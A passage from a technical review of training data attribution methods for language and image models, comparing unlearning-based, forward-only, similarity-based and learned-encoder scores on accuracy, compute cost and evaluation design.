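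| Version of the score | Probability rises from 0.20 to 0.25 | Probability falls from 0.20 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* | +0.22 | −0.29 |
| Berdoz and colleagues | 25% | 25% |

Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable. In the version that ignores the sign, an average above 100% means that at least some of the top-ranked texts more than doubled the query's probability, because a probability cannot fall by more than 100%.

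Berdoz and colleagues don't state how many parameters their two models have. The Wikipedia model was trained on 230 million tokens, over 100 times as many as the literary model. On Wikipedia, random texts changed the query's probability by 2% to 9%, depending on how many texts the step used, so scores near 100% are well above noise. On the literary text, random texts already changed it by 43% to 54%.

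The literary test also included Gecko, a search tool that compares texts by meaning without using the model under study. Gecko did better with the single top-ranked text, scoring 128% against 98%, and with the top three. Berdoz and colleagues' method did better with ten or more texts, scoring 355% against 216% at ten. They suggest that influence on style may be spread over many passages. On these results, an investigator who wants only one or two sources has little reason to run their slower method.

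### What each query costs

The table compares what the methods do for each new query. It leaves out the gradients needed to estimate a Fisher matrix, and the pass through the original model that Forward-INF, UnTrac-Inv and Wang and colleagues' method need once for all queries.

| Method | What it alters | Curvature | Passes over the training data per query | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
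| Forward-INF | The model, by ascent on the query | No correction | 1 | Stable Diffusion, about 860 million parameters |
| Wang and colleagues | Key and value matrices, by ascent on the query | Diagonal Fisher matrix | 1, with 10 or 20 noise levels per image | Fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion |
| UnTrac | The model, by ascent on each training dataset | Rescaling by the training algorithm | None, after one unlearning run per training dataset | T5-XL, 3 billion parameters |
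| UnTrac-Inv | The model, by ascent on the test texts | Rescaling by the training algorithm | 1 | T5-XL, 3 billion parameters |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Two copies, by ascent and descent on the query | Diagonal Fisher matrix | 2 | GPT-2 architecture, size not stated |

Berdoz and colleagues concede that two passes over the training data are impractical for commercial language models. Diffusion models require even more computation, because each image needs a forward pass at several levels of noise. In Wang and colleagues' first paper, unlearning a picture took two minutes, but measuring the loss on every training image took 20 hours, longer than training a new model.

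The methods are also hard to tune. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* criticises earlier unlearning methods for being sensitive to their settings, offering little control over the unlearning, and using overly simple scores. Besides continuing to train on the original data, its method adds a rule for when to stop unlearning and replaces the plain difference in loss with a different score.

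### Replacing the passes with a lookup

*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that needs hours for each query to train a faster one. It first improves the slow method by replacing the diagonal Fisher matrix with the more detailed EK-FAC approximation. With 4,000 images removed, this increased the rise in loss from 9.8 to 10.7 on the scale used above, further evidence that better curvature estimates give better rankings.

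They then use the slow method to train a lookup:

1. Generate 5,000 pictures to serve as practice queries.
2. For each one, find the 10,000 training images that look most similar, and rank them with the slow method.
3. Train a small network to turn every picture and its caption into a list of numbers, so that the lists for a query and a training image are most alike when the slow method ranks that image highly.
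4. Store the lists for the training images. For a new query, compute its list and find the closest ones.

On MSCOCO, a query took 2.28 hours with the slow method and 18.7 milliseconds with the lookup, making the lookup more than 400,000 times as fast. The lookup lost some accuracy. With 500 images removed, the rise in loss above the random level was about three quarters as large as with the slow method. The same image and caption features without the extra training reached about three fifths, so ordinary similarity accounts for most of the lookup's success.

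The practice rankings took 1,250 hours of processor time. At 2.28 hours per query, the lookup saves computation overall after about 550 queries. The lookup would suit a company that wants to pay contributors whenever its generator draws on their pictures, but not an investigator checking a few suspicious outputs.

Wang and colleagues also built a lookup for Stable Diffusion and a collection of 400 million images. Computing the practice rankings took about 15,000 hours of processor time. Retraining a model of that size would have taken too much computation, so they could check only whether the lookup reproduced the slow method's rankings. Those rankings closely followed the words of the prompt. For one prompt that mentioned magical owls, the top-ranked images showed owls even though the generated picture had none.

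The words of a prompt may really determine which training images matter. Alternatively, the slow method might favour captions because it alters only the matrices that process the prompt, although it altered the same matrices on MSCOCO, where visual features mattered more. There is no way to tell which explanation is right without retraining. A lookup also copies any mistakes made by the method that trained it.

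The lookup also loses the size of each influence. When Wang and colleagues trained the small network to predict scores instead of ranks, it ranked images very poorly. So the lookup can rank one image above another without showing whether the first influenced the picture a lot or hardly at all, which is a serious problem for anyone dividing up payments.

Two papers use other methods as the teacher. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) also trains a lookup for diffusion models, but its teacher needs only one forward and one backward pass for each training image or query, so collecting practice scores takes much less compute. The finished lookup computes an image's list of numbers from the generator's internal signals in a single forward pass. *Influcoder* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Its teacher ranks training texts by their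 gradients on a small set of added parameters, and a compact text model learns to reproduce the ranking. The method uses no unlearning.

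## Can influence be computed with no gradients at all?

Forward-INF, the related unlearning methods and the lookups all still compute some gradients. *For-Value* (Deng, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that runs no backward passes and doesn't change the model. It scores training examples with numbers that a forward pass already produces. Deng and colleagues designed it to choose fine-tuning data for language models and vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

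### The last layer's gradient

A language model predicts text one token at a time. At each position, its layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score by multiplying h by a matrix W, which has one row per token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The prediction error e is a list with one entry per token. The entry for the correct token is one minus its probability, and the entry for any other token is the negative of its probability. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 and two others 0.3 and 0.1, the error is (0.4, −0.3, −0.1).

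The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability. Raising token i's score lowers this loss at the rate eᵢ, and raising Wᵢⱼ raises that score at the rate hⱼ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ is −eᵢhⱼ. A forward pass gives both e and h, which are enough to compute the whole gradient of the last layer.

To compare two tokens, For-Value multiplies their gradients entry by entry and adds the results. The sum splits into two parts:

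Σᵢⱼ (eᵢhⱼ)(e′ᵢh′ⱼ) = (e · e′)(h · h′)

The first part measures how similar the model's errors are on the two tokens, and the second measures how similar its hidden vectors are. For whole texts, For-Value sums this product over every pair of tokens, one from the query's answer and one from the training example's answer. A positive score means a training step on the example would make the query's answer more likely.

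The result is a plain gradient product, like one term of TracIn, restricted to the last layer. The method therefore does use a gradient, but one simple enough to calculate from a formula without a backward pass.

Earlier work also combined errors with similarity. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) wrote a network's prediction as a weighted sum over its training examples, using their last-layer activations. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) splits the influence function into the error on the query, the error on the training example and a similarity between the two examples. It favours the first layer over the last for language data.

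### An example with three words

Suppose the vocabulary is "Paris", "London" and "Rome", and the correct answer is "Paris" for the query and for training examples A and B.

| | Error | Hidden vector | Product of errors with the query | Product of hidden vectors with the query | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) | (1, 0) | – | – | – |
| A | (0.5, −0.25, −0.25) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
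| B | (0.02, −0.01, −0.01) | (1, 0) | 0.012 | 1.0 | 0.012 |

The table leaves out further entries of the hidden vectors that are zero for the query. They add nothing to the products, but they let the model make different predictions for B and the query.

Hidden-vector similarity alone would rank B first. For-Value ranks A first because the model already gives B's answer a probability of 98%, so training on B would change the model little. One training step of size 0.1 on the last layer confirms this ranking. A step on A raises the query's probability of "Paris" from 0.600 to 0.614, while a step on B raises it only to 0.601.

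The errors also show when a training example conflicts with the query. Suppose example C has the same hidden vector as the query, including the omitted entries, but its label is "London". Its error is (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1), so its score is −0.44, and a training step on C lowers the probability of "Paris" to 0.573. Hidden-vector similarity alone can't distinguish C from a helpful example.

### What the score leaves out

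Deng and colleagues justify using only the last layer with the unconstrained features assumption, which treats the entries of every hidden vector as free parameters. Under this assumption, training on a text changes only that text's hidden vectors and W, which all texts share. Training can therefore affect the query only through W, unless a training input is identical to the query's input.

In a real network, the same earlier layers produce every hidden vector, so a training step on one text also changes the hidden vectors of others. The assumption removes this effect. In Llama-2-13B, one of the models in the experiments, W holds little more than 1% of the parameters. The assumption is even less realistic when developers fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, usually in the attention and other inner layers, and keeps the original weights fixed. W then doesn't change, so all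 of the influence passes through parameters that the score leaves out.

The theorem also excludes training examples whose input is identical to the query. Deng and colleagues show that such an example has a second effect, through the shared hidden vector, which the score omits. They consider this restriction mild because training inputs usually differ from the query. It matters more to an investigator looking for leaked test questions, because they are searching for exact copies.

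The score also describes only one moment in training. In most of their experiments, Deng and colleagues compute it on the pretrained model, before fine-tuning, and they note that an example's value may change as training continues. On a finished model, the score could miss the examples the model learned best, because a memorised text has an error close to zero and therefore a score close to zero. Akyürek and colleagues found the same saturation with TracIn.

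### Keeping the calculation small

Comparing two 200-token answers token by token involves 40,000 pairs. For-Value avoids this by adding up the products of errors and hidden vectors within each text, which gives one matrix per text, and then multiplying the two matrices entry by entry.

Each matrix would still need a row for every token in the vocabulary, which can mean more than 100,000 rows. For-Value keeps only the rows for tokens that appear in the query or in the current batch of training examples, typically fewer than 2,000. Deng and colleagues justify this by observing that the model puts most of its probability on those tokens.

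In the three-word example, if "Rome" did not appear in the batch, A's score would fall from 0.24 to 0.22. The error could be larger if the model strongly expected a wrong word that none of the texts contained. An example's score can also depend slightly on which other examples are in its batch.

### Finding examples of the same kind

Deng and colleagues tested the method on three text tasks, each with ten classes. In one task, the classes are ways of changing a sentence, such as reversing the order of its words. In the other two, they are types of arithmetic problem, and only one of these two tasks includes written reasoning. Each class has 90 training examples and 10 queries.

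The baselines for For-Value included a plain gradient product and two influence-function methods, DataInf and HyperINF, which approximate the inverse Hessian with little computation. All three used LoRA gradients from a fine-tuned model, at whichever checkpoint gave the best test results. Another baseline, plain embeddings, multiplies the summed hidden vectors and ignores the errors.

The table gives recall, the share of top-ranked training examples that belong to the query's class. A random ranking would score about 0.10.

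| Method | Sentences, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Sentences, Llama-2-13B | Maths with reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Maths with reasoning, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient product | 0.370 | 0.985 | 0.524 | 0.258 |
| DataInf | 0.826 | 0.997 | 0.892 | 0.996 |
| HyperINF | 0.934 | 0.998 | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| Plain embeddings | 0.148 | 0.563 | 0.198 | 0.270 |
| For-Value | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

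For-Value had the highest recall in every column, though its lead over DataInf on Llama was tiny. Deng and colleagues take its advantage over the plain gradient product as evidence that the last layer is enough. But the two methods also used different versions of the model, one before fine-tuning and one after, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of layer.

They also tested on 800 photographs of cats and dogs with half the labels swapped. For each query photograph, a method should rank correctly labelled photographs of the same animal above all the others. The measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen photograph from the first group ranks above a randomly chosen one from the rest.

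On Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, For-Value had an AUC of 0.995, while DataInf and HyperINF both reached 1.000. On the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, For-Value scored 0.885 and HyperINF 0.770. That lead is less impressive than it looks, because a method that sorted the photographs perfectly by animal and ignored the labels would have an AUC of 0.83 if the swaps are spread evenly.

### The problem with class labels

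None of these identification tests involves retraining. They count a training example as influential if it belongs to the query's class and, in the mislabelling test, has a correct label. In the sentence task, all 90 examples in the query's class count as equally influential, so a method can get a perfect score with those examples in any order, even if removing some of them would have no effect.

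A method can also identify the classes without using the model. Each prompt in the sentence task begins with a made-up chatbot name that is different for each class, so searching for that name would get every query in the task right. The arithmetic problems in each class use one fixed template with new numbers.

The basic idea comes from the identical class test, which Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) proposed for a different purpose in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. The test checks whether the training example that a method ranks first has the same class as the model's prediction. They reasoned that users will distrust a model that classifies a photograph as a cat because it resembles a dog. They describe the test as a minimal requirement for plausibility, meaning whether an explanation convinces users. They needed a separate test for faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation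 reflects how the model reached its prediction.

The influence function of Koh and Liang passed the separate check of whether the ranking changes when a random model replaces the trained one, but it scored only 0.372 on the identical class test. This low score doesn't prove that it estimated influence badly. An accurate influence ranking could do badly on a test based on shared classes, because an unusual example from another class can have a large effect, and the high-scoring sentences in *Under the Influence* did not always contain the property under study.

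### Comparing hidden vectors directly

If shared classes were the right standard, a much simpler method might be enough. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, used fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to compare influence functions with RepSim, which ranks training examples by how similar their last-token hidden vectors are to the query's.

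In one test, 20 harmful examples were hidden among 230 ordinary ones, and harmful responses were used as queries. On Llama, RepSim's top result was a harmful example 97.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% for DataInf. RepSim was less successful at finding the whole group, since only about half of its top 20 results were harmful. It also did better than influence functions at finding examples with the same hidden trigger phrase as the query.

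Li, Zhao and colleagues got nearly the opposite results from Deng and colleagues, even though they used versions of the same sentence and arithmetic tasks and a measure close to recall. That measure, coverage, is the share of a class that a method finds when it returns as many examples as the class contains.

| | Li, Zhao and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Deng and colleagues, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
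| DataInf, sentences | 24% | 99.7% |
| Hidden-vector similarity, sentences | 98% | 56% |
| DataInf, maths with reasoning | 85% | 99.6% |
| Hidden-vector similarity, maths with reasoning | 100% | 27% |

DataInf's higher scores in the second column are probably due in part to Deng and colleagues picking its best checkpoint. They report that influence function results vary a lot between checkpoints, and that held-out loss doesn't predict which checkpoint will do best.

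Of the two versions of hidden-vector similarity, RepSim uses a fine-tuned model's vector at the last token, which has the whole text before it, while plain embeddings add up the vectors for every token in the answer and take the dot product. The dot product favours long vectors, just as TracIn favours long gradients. Hanawa and colleagues found that dividing by the vectors' lengths, which gives the cosine similarity, raised the score on the identical class test from 0.579 to 0.888 with the same last-layer vectors.

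So the low scores for plain embeddings show that one version of hidden-vector similarity works badly, but they are only weak evidence that For-Value would beat a well-designed version such as RepSim, which Deng and colleagues did not include.

### Why influence functions might fail on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results of influence functions. One reason is damping, which adds a small number to the diagonal of the Hessian so that a computer can invert it. They argue that in large models damping makes the inverse close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which would remove most of the correction for curvature. Another reason is that fine-tuning may not reach a clear minimum.

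The third, which they call the most fundamental, is that changes in a model's parameters don't reliably reflect changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, whether the data was harmless or harmful. But the harmful data raised the share of dangerous requests it complied with by about 91 percentage points, while the harmless data barely changed that share.

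This argument is weaker than it seems. The experiment shows that the size of a parameter change is a poor guide to behaviour, but influence functions also depend on the direction of the change. They multiply the change by the query's gradient, so two changes of the same size can have very different estimated effects.

Li, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples that each method ranked highest. Training on the examples RepSim ranked highest gave better accuracy than training on those from influence functions, both on the sentence task and on a task about emotions. All the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. This is better evidence than the class labels because it measures the effect of training. However, it tests whether a set of examples is useful for teaching a task, not which examples caused a given prediction.

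### Later comparisons

Researchers have since questioned whether similarity should count as attribution. *DATE-LM* lists RepSim as a baseline that does no attribution. It also tests methods on a harder search for harmful data, in which the harmless examples include refusals of toxic requests. These refusals share the topic and style of the harmful data, so a method can't succeed just by recognising the topic. Attribution methods performed substantially worse on this harder search.

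*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a model's own representations to find similar training data but labels the result "Similarity not causation". It explains that a claim about influence would require estimating what retraining would do.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, measured how closely hidden-state and gradient methods agree when ranking training examples. They fine-tuned seven language models, with up to eight billion parameters, on five datasets and compared 12 methods, including RepSim. One test used one method's scores for two training examples to predict which of the two another method would rank higher. When one method used hidden states and the other used gradients, the predictions were right at most about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy consistently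 exceeded 75% only between methods of the same type.

Hidden-vector similarity is therefore a poor substitute for a gradient score. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain models to check which ranking was more accurate. They also did not test For-Value, which could fall between the two types of method because it uses hidden vectors to compute a product of gradients.

Similarity still carries some information about influence. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 queries, using both BM25 and EK-FAC. On OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists overlapped by 11%, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. When they used gradients without the Hessian, the overlap fell to 1%. They suggest finding candidates with a text search and then ranking them with an influence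 method.

### Choosing data for fine-tuning

For-Value's strongest results come from data selection. Deng and colleagues used it to rank the training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the top 5%. The model answered 48.3% of the test questions correctly, compared with 42.8% when they selected the problems with HyperINF and 47.8% when they trained on the full set.

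The queries were the test questions, so the selection used information that a developer would not normally have. The model had also trained on the whole dataset once before the final fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that 5% of the data can replace the rest.

Another experiment used 5,000 medical reasoning examples, about 40% of them damaged by deleting words or inserting nonsense such as "foo" and "bar". The model fine-tuned on For-Value's top 10% averaged 62.4% accuracy on five medical tests, compared with 60.3% for the model fine-tuned on HyperINF's top 10% and 59.8% for the original model.

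Deng and colleagues also report the share of each method's chosen examples that were undamaged. It was 84% for For-Value, 33% for DataInf and 15% for HyperINF, compared with about 60% for a random choice. DataInf and HyperINF may have done worse than chance because nonsense words are hard to predict and therefore produce large gradients.

Most of the examples HyperINF selected were damaged, but they trained a better model than the examples selected by DataInf or the plain gradient product, both of which picked more clean ones. Finding clean data is evidently a different task from finding useful data. The published comparisons also don't include a random subset of the same size, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from how the examples were chosen.

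On a medical task with images, For-Value led with 10% of the data, but HyperINF was slightly ahead with 20%, at 53.0% against 52.7%.

Deng and colleagues left plain embeddings out of the selection experiments because these had performed poorly in the earlier tests, so the experiments lack an important comparison. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes RDS+, which selects data using a model's representations. A model trained on the data RDS+ selected outperformed the official version of Tülu 3, an openly released model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

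### Speed and access

For-Value is fast because it can process large batches and needs no training beforehand. On the identification tasks, it took at most a few hundred seconds, even for a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, and its recall stayed close to 1. The two largest models ran on four processors, and one of them computed the scores. Deng and colleagues estimated that HyperINF would take about six hours for the 32-billion-parameter model, by timing a tenth of the queries and multiplying by ten. These tasks had at most 900 training examples, so the times are weak evidence of how long it would take to search millions of documents.

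The speedup was smaller in the data-selection experiments. For-Value took 0.3 hours on GSM8K, compared with 1.4 for the plain gradient product and 2.4 for HyperINF. Across the three selection tasks, it was between 2.5 and 4.7 times as fast as the plain gradient product, which is close to the factor of three expected from skipping the backward pass.

For-Value has an advantage over Forward-INF when there are many queries. The hidden vectors and errors of the training examples don't depend on the query, so one pass over the training data is enough for all the queries. However, storing the results can take a lot of space. For a 500-token text, the hidden vectors alone take about eight megabytes if each has 4,096 entries and each entry takes four bytes. This is one reason to train an encoder that compresses each text into a short list of numbers.

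The method avoids computing gradients but still needs access to the inside of the model. It requires the hidden vector at every token of the answer and the probabilities of all the tokens in the batch vocabulary. Anyone who holds the weights can record both during a forward pass. Public APIs rarely return them in full, so a customer who can only send prompts and read the replies cannot compute the score.

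## Can the gradients be paid for once, so that each query needs only forward passes?

Suppose an AI company pays newspapers according to how much their articles contribute to each of its chatbot's answers. The chatbot may give millions of answers a day, but the list of newspapers is short and rarely changes. For these royalties, it makes more sense to do the heavy computation once so that each answer needs little. Forward-INF needs little preparation but a new pass over the training data for every query, so it better suits cases with few queries and sources that change often.

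The price of a generated image limits how much can be spent on tracing it to its training data. Wang and colleagues point out that image generators typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture. Their slow unlearning method takes about two hours per query with 100,000 training images, so tracing one picture would cost about $4 on a single processor rented at, say, two dollars an hour.

### Saving the effect of a training example

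Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, propose a method for this situation and give the New York Times as an example of a publisher to compensate. They simulate how the model would change if one training example counted slightly more or slightly less, save both changes, and test them on each query that arrives. With n training examples and a small number ε, the procedure for a training example z is:

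1. Start from the trained model and take T steps of gradient descent on the training loss plus ε/n times the loss on z.
2. Start again from the trained model and take T steps on the training loss minus ε/n times the loss on z.
3. Subtract the original parameters from the final ones in each case, and save the two shifts, Δ⁺ and Δ⁻.
4. For a query q, add each shift to the original parameters, run q through both altered models, and compare the losses:

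score of z for q = (loss on q with Δ⁺ − loss on q with Δ⁻) / (2ε/n)

A positive score means giving z more weight makes the model worse at the query. "Forward-only" in the title refers to step 4. Steps 1 and 2 need 2T gradient steps for every training example of interest, but run only once.

Taking the difference between two runs also removes any change that further training would have caused anyway. Ma and Nyarko offer a version that skips the second run and uses −Δ⁺ in place of Δ⁻, which halves the simulation. But if the model was still improving when its training stopped, Δ⁺ includes a drift unrelated to z, which becomes part of the score. The drift adds roughly the same amount to every example's score for a given query, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it does change the sizes of the scores, which a royalty depends on.

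### How repeated steps approximate the inverse Hessian

Close to the trained parameters, the gradient of the training loss is roughly the Hessian H multiplied by the distance moved. With a step size of η, each step of the first run therefore gives:

new shift ≈ (I − ηH) × (old shift) − η(ε/n) ∇L(z)

The last term is a push from z, and it is the same at every step. The factor I − ηH (I is the identity matrix) shrinks the earlier pushes, most strongly in directions where the curvature is high. After T steps, the pushes add up to:

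Δ⁺ ≈ −(ε/n) · η [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + … + (I − ηH)ᵀ⁻¹] ∇L(z)

(The exponent in the last term is T minus 1.) This is a geometric series. With one parameter, a curvature of 4 and a step size of 0.1, the factor 1 − ηH is 0.6, so the terms are 0.1, 0.06, 0.036 and so on. Their sum approaches 1/4, the inverse of the curvature. For matrices, the sum approaches H⁻¹, so the score approaches n times the influence function of Koh and Liang.

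The table shows the total for three curvatures. The last column adds damping, which Ma and Nyarko use to keep the simulation stable. Damping of 0.4 adds 0.4 to every curvature.

| Curvature | 1 step | 10 steps | 200 steps | Exact inverse | 200 steps, damping 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 8.66 | 10 | 2.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 257 | −5 | 4.91 |

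After one step the total is 0.10 regardless of the curvature, so the score is a plain gradient product. Later steps gradually correct for curvature, quickly where it is high and slowly where it is low. Where the curvature is negative, as it can be in a deep network, the total grows without limit. Damping of 0.4 prevents this but also cuts the answer for the second row from 10 to 2, so the stable result is an influence function for a somewhat different Hessian.

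The series diverges if the step size is too large. For a curvature of 4, this happens at any step size above 0.5, because the factor is then smaller than −1. The highest curvature in the network therefore limits the step size, and the lowest determines how many steps the simulation needs. In the experiments, accuracy rose steeply over the first 200 steps and then levelled off. A step size of 0.03 gave the steadiest improvement. Larger steps improved accuracy faster at first but later reduced it.

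### Results on a very small network

Ma and Nyarko tested the method on a network with 0.11 million parameters that classifies MNIST digits. The method's LDS was 0.49, and its scores had a correlation of 0.022 with leave-one-out retraining. Both figures matched or beat those of the other methods in the benchmark, including TRAK.

A correlation of 0.022 accounts for less than 0.05% of the variation, so the scores are almost useless for predicting the effect of deleting one image. The other methods did no better, probably because of the training noise that Nguyen and colleagues measured. The LDS is more encouraging, but it is mainly evidence about groups of examples and comes from one tiny network. The paper derives the computational requirements from formulas and reports no measured running times.

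### A thousand publishers and a billion parameters

For a model with one billion parameters, each shift takes 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Two shifts for each of 1,000 publishers take 8 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks. The company would need to store them at high precision, because rounding could erase such small shifts.

With 200 steps per run, the simulation takes 400,000 gradient steps. Ma and Nyarko count each step as one backpropagation and describe the total as independent of the size of the training set. The loss in their equations is an average over all the training data, so the total is independent of its size only if each step uses a small batch instead. With batches of 100 documents, the simulation needs 40 million gradients, which take about as much computation as 120 million forward passes.

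Scoring each answer then takes 2,000 forward passes, two per publisher. Generating an answer takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass over its text, so scoring it would take about 2,000 times as much computation as generating it. The method takes little computation per query only when there are very few sources.

The difference between the two losses is approximately the query's gradient multiplied by the difference between the two shifts. With many sources, it is therefore faster to run one backward pass on the query and then compute 1,000 of these products from the same shifts, which would give nearly the same scores. The table compares the options for a training set of one million documents, in units of forward passes, with a gradient counted as three. It excludes the time to read files from disk.

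| Method | In advance | Per query |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-INF | 1 million | 1 million |
| Stored shifts, tested with forward passes | 120 million | 2,000 |
| Stored shifts, multiplied by the query's gradient | 120 million | About 5 |
| Stored gradients of the training documents | 3 million | About 3 |

On these assumptions, using the stored shifts takes less total computation than Forward-INF after about 120 queries. But storing training gradients takes less computation both in advance and per query, so the case for forward-only scoring is weak unless the company's servers can't run backward passes at all. Ma and Nyarko argue that even one backward pass per user query would be prohibitive, but while two forward passes take less computation than one gradient, 2,000 take more.

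Scoring the million documents one by one would be far worse, requiring 8 petabytes of shifts and two million forward passes per query. Grouping them by publisher avoids this and produces effects large enough to measure. It also matches how a company would pay. To score a publisher, the simulation changes the weight of all its documents together, and for small changes the publisher's score is the sum of its documents' scores.

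This sum may not accurately predict what would happen if a publisher withdrew its whole archive, because other newspapers may have printed the same agency reports. Some scores will also show that a publisher made the answer less likely, so the company still needs a rule for turning positive and negative scores into payments.

### Collecting the gradients during training

Attribution methods usually make one or two extra passes over the data to store training gradients, and *Traceprop* (2026) reports that these passes often take more computation than the fine-tuning itself. Its method, like dattri-LLM, instead collects each example's gradient during training. It also compresses the gradients on the GPU before saving them and accumulates the statistics for the curvature correction during training, so it needs no extra passes.

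The saved gradients were computed while the model was still changing, so, like TracIn's checkpoints, they reflect the course of training rather than the finished model.

### Training an encoder on measured effects

Another way to do the heavy computation in advance is to train a small model to predict influence. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) present AirRep, a text encoder with 30 million parameters. It turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, and the dot product of two lists is the influence score. Scoring a training example then takes one forward pass through the small encoder and none through the language model.

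Most learned estimators copy the scores of a slower method. AirRep instead learns from the results of real training runs:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of 1,000 examples from a pool of 100,000.
2. Fine-tune a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each subset, and measure its loss on 10,000 other examples.
3. Rescale the losses on each of these examples, so that easy and hard ones count alike.
4. Repeat with 99 more pools, for a total of 10,000 fine-tuned models.
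5. Train the encoder to give the higher score to whichever of two subsets led to the lower loss.

Fine-tuning is partly random, so a tiny difference in loss between two subsets may be due to chance. Sun and colleagues ignore pairs whose rescaled losses differ by less than 0.1 and give more weight to larger differences, up to a cap. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024), which studies this kind of training more generally, found that training on many noisy measurements that each take little computation can work well. It also notes that the approach may fail when the noise is too high, and that it is hard to predict how much computation the measurements will need.

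AirRep also replaces the usual sum or average of a group's scores with a weighted average, in which each member's weight grows exponentially with the absolute value of its score. Suppose three examples score 2.0, 0.1 and −0.1 for a query. Their plain average is 0.67. AirRep gives them weights of about 0.77, 0.115 and 0.115, so the group scores 1.54. One highly relevant example therefore still counts in a group of mostly irrelevant ones.

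Sun and colleagues compared AirRep with LoGRA and with GTE-Small, the general-purpose text encoder they trained AirRep from. The table gives the LDS on four fine-tuning datasets that they did not use to train AirRep. FLAN covers 66 language tasks, Alpaca and Tulu contain instructions with answers, and SafeRLHF contains safe and unsafe answers.

| Method | Numbers stored per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
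|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small | 384 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| LoGRA, small | 1,152 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| LoGRA, large | 18,432 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| AirRep | 384 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

AirRep clearly beat the larger version of LoGRA on two datasets and roughly tied with it on the other two. It ran about 80 times as fast and used 1/48 of the storage. On SafeRLHF, ordinary text similarity did as well as LoGRA.

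Most of AirRep's lead comes from how it combines examples. With plain averaging, its mean LDS was 0.198, compared with 0.184 for LoGRA. AirRep was also trained to predict almost exactly what the LDS measures, the effect of a random subset of training data on the loss. The results therefore show that AirRep is a strong method for scoring groups of documents, such as a publisher's articles, but they are weaker evidence that it can find the one document behind an answer.

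The full training took about 200 processor-hours, with about 20 hours on eight A100 processors for the measurements and five hours on an eight-processor machine for the encoder. Sun and colleagues calculate that a smaller version, which is trained on a hundredth of the data and roughly matches the small LoGRA, catches up with it after 475,000 examples, when both methods have used 5.6 processor-hours. After 24 hours, the smaller version could have scored over 100 million examples and LoGRA about two million. At those speeds, the full version would catch up after about 17 million examples.

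### Imitating an existing score

Collecting measurements from training runs takes a lot of compute. In *Neural Networks for Learnable and Scalable Influence Estimation of Instruction Fine-Tuning Data*, Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür (2025) instead train a small network, with two layers and 204,900 parameters, to imitate influence scores that other methods produce. An existing text encoder turns each of two examples into a list of 1,024 numbers, and the network converts the combined list into a score between 0 and 1.

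The network is trained to predict the scores that other methods produce. One of these methods is LESS, which compares gradients for small matrices added to the model. Another is DELIFT, which runs a language model on pairs of examples to estimate how useful one is for the other. Scores are computed for only 5% of the training examples against 5% of the target examples, or 0.25% of all pairs, and the network predicts the scores for the rest.

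Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür report a mean squared error of 0.067 when the network imitates DELIFT, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. A mean squared error of 0.067 is only a little lower than the 0.083 that would result from always predicting 0.5 if the true scores were spread evenly over the scale. They say that most scores are nearly alike, in which case always predicting the average would give an error even lower than 0.083. They compare the network only with random numbers and with always predicting zero.

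The data-selection results are more convincing. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 30% of one dataset and measured the word overlap between its answers and the reference answers. The score was 51.2 when LESS chose the examples, 51.6 when the network imitating LESS chose them, and 41.7 when they were chosen at random. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest that the network's errors do little harm when the goal is to choose thousands of useful examples. Attribution requires more accuracy because it depends on the few extreme scores.

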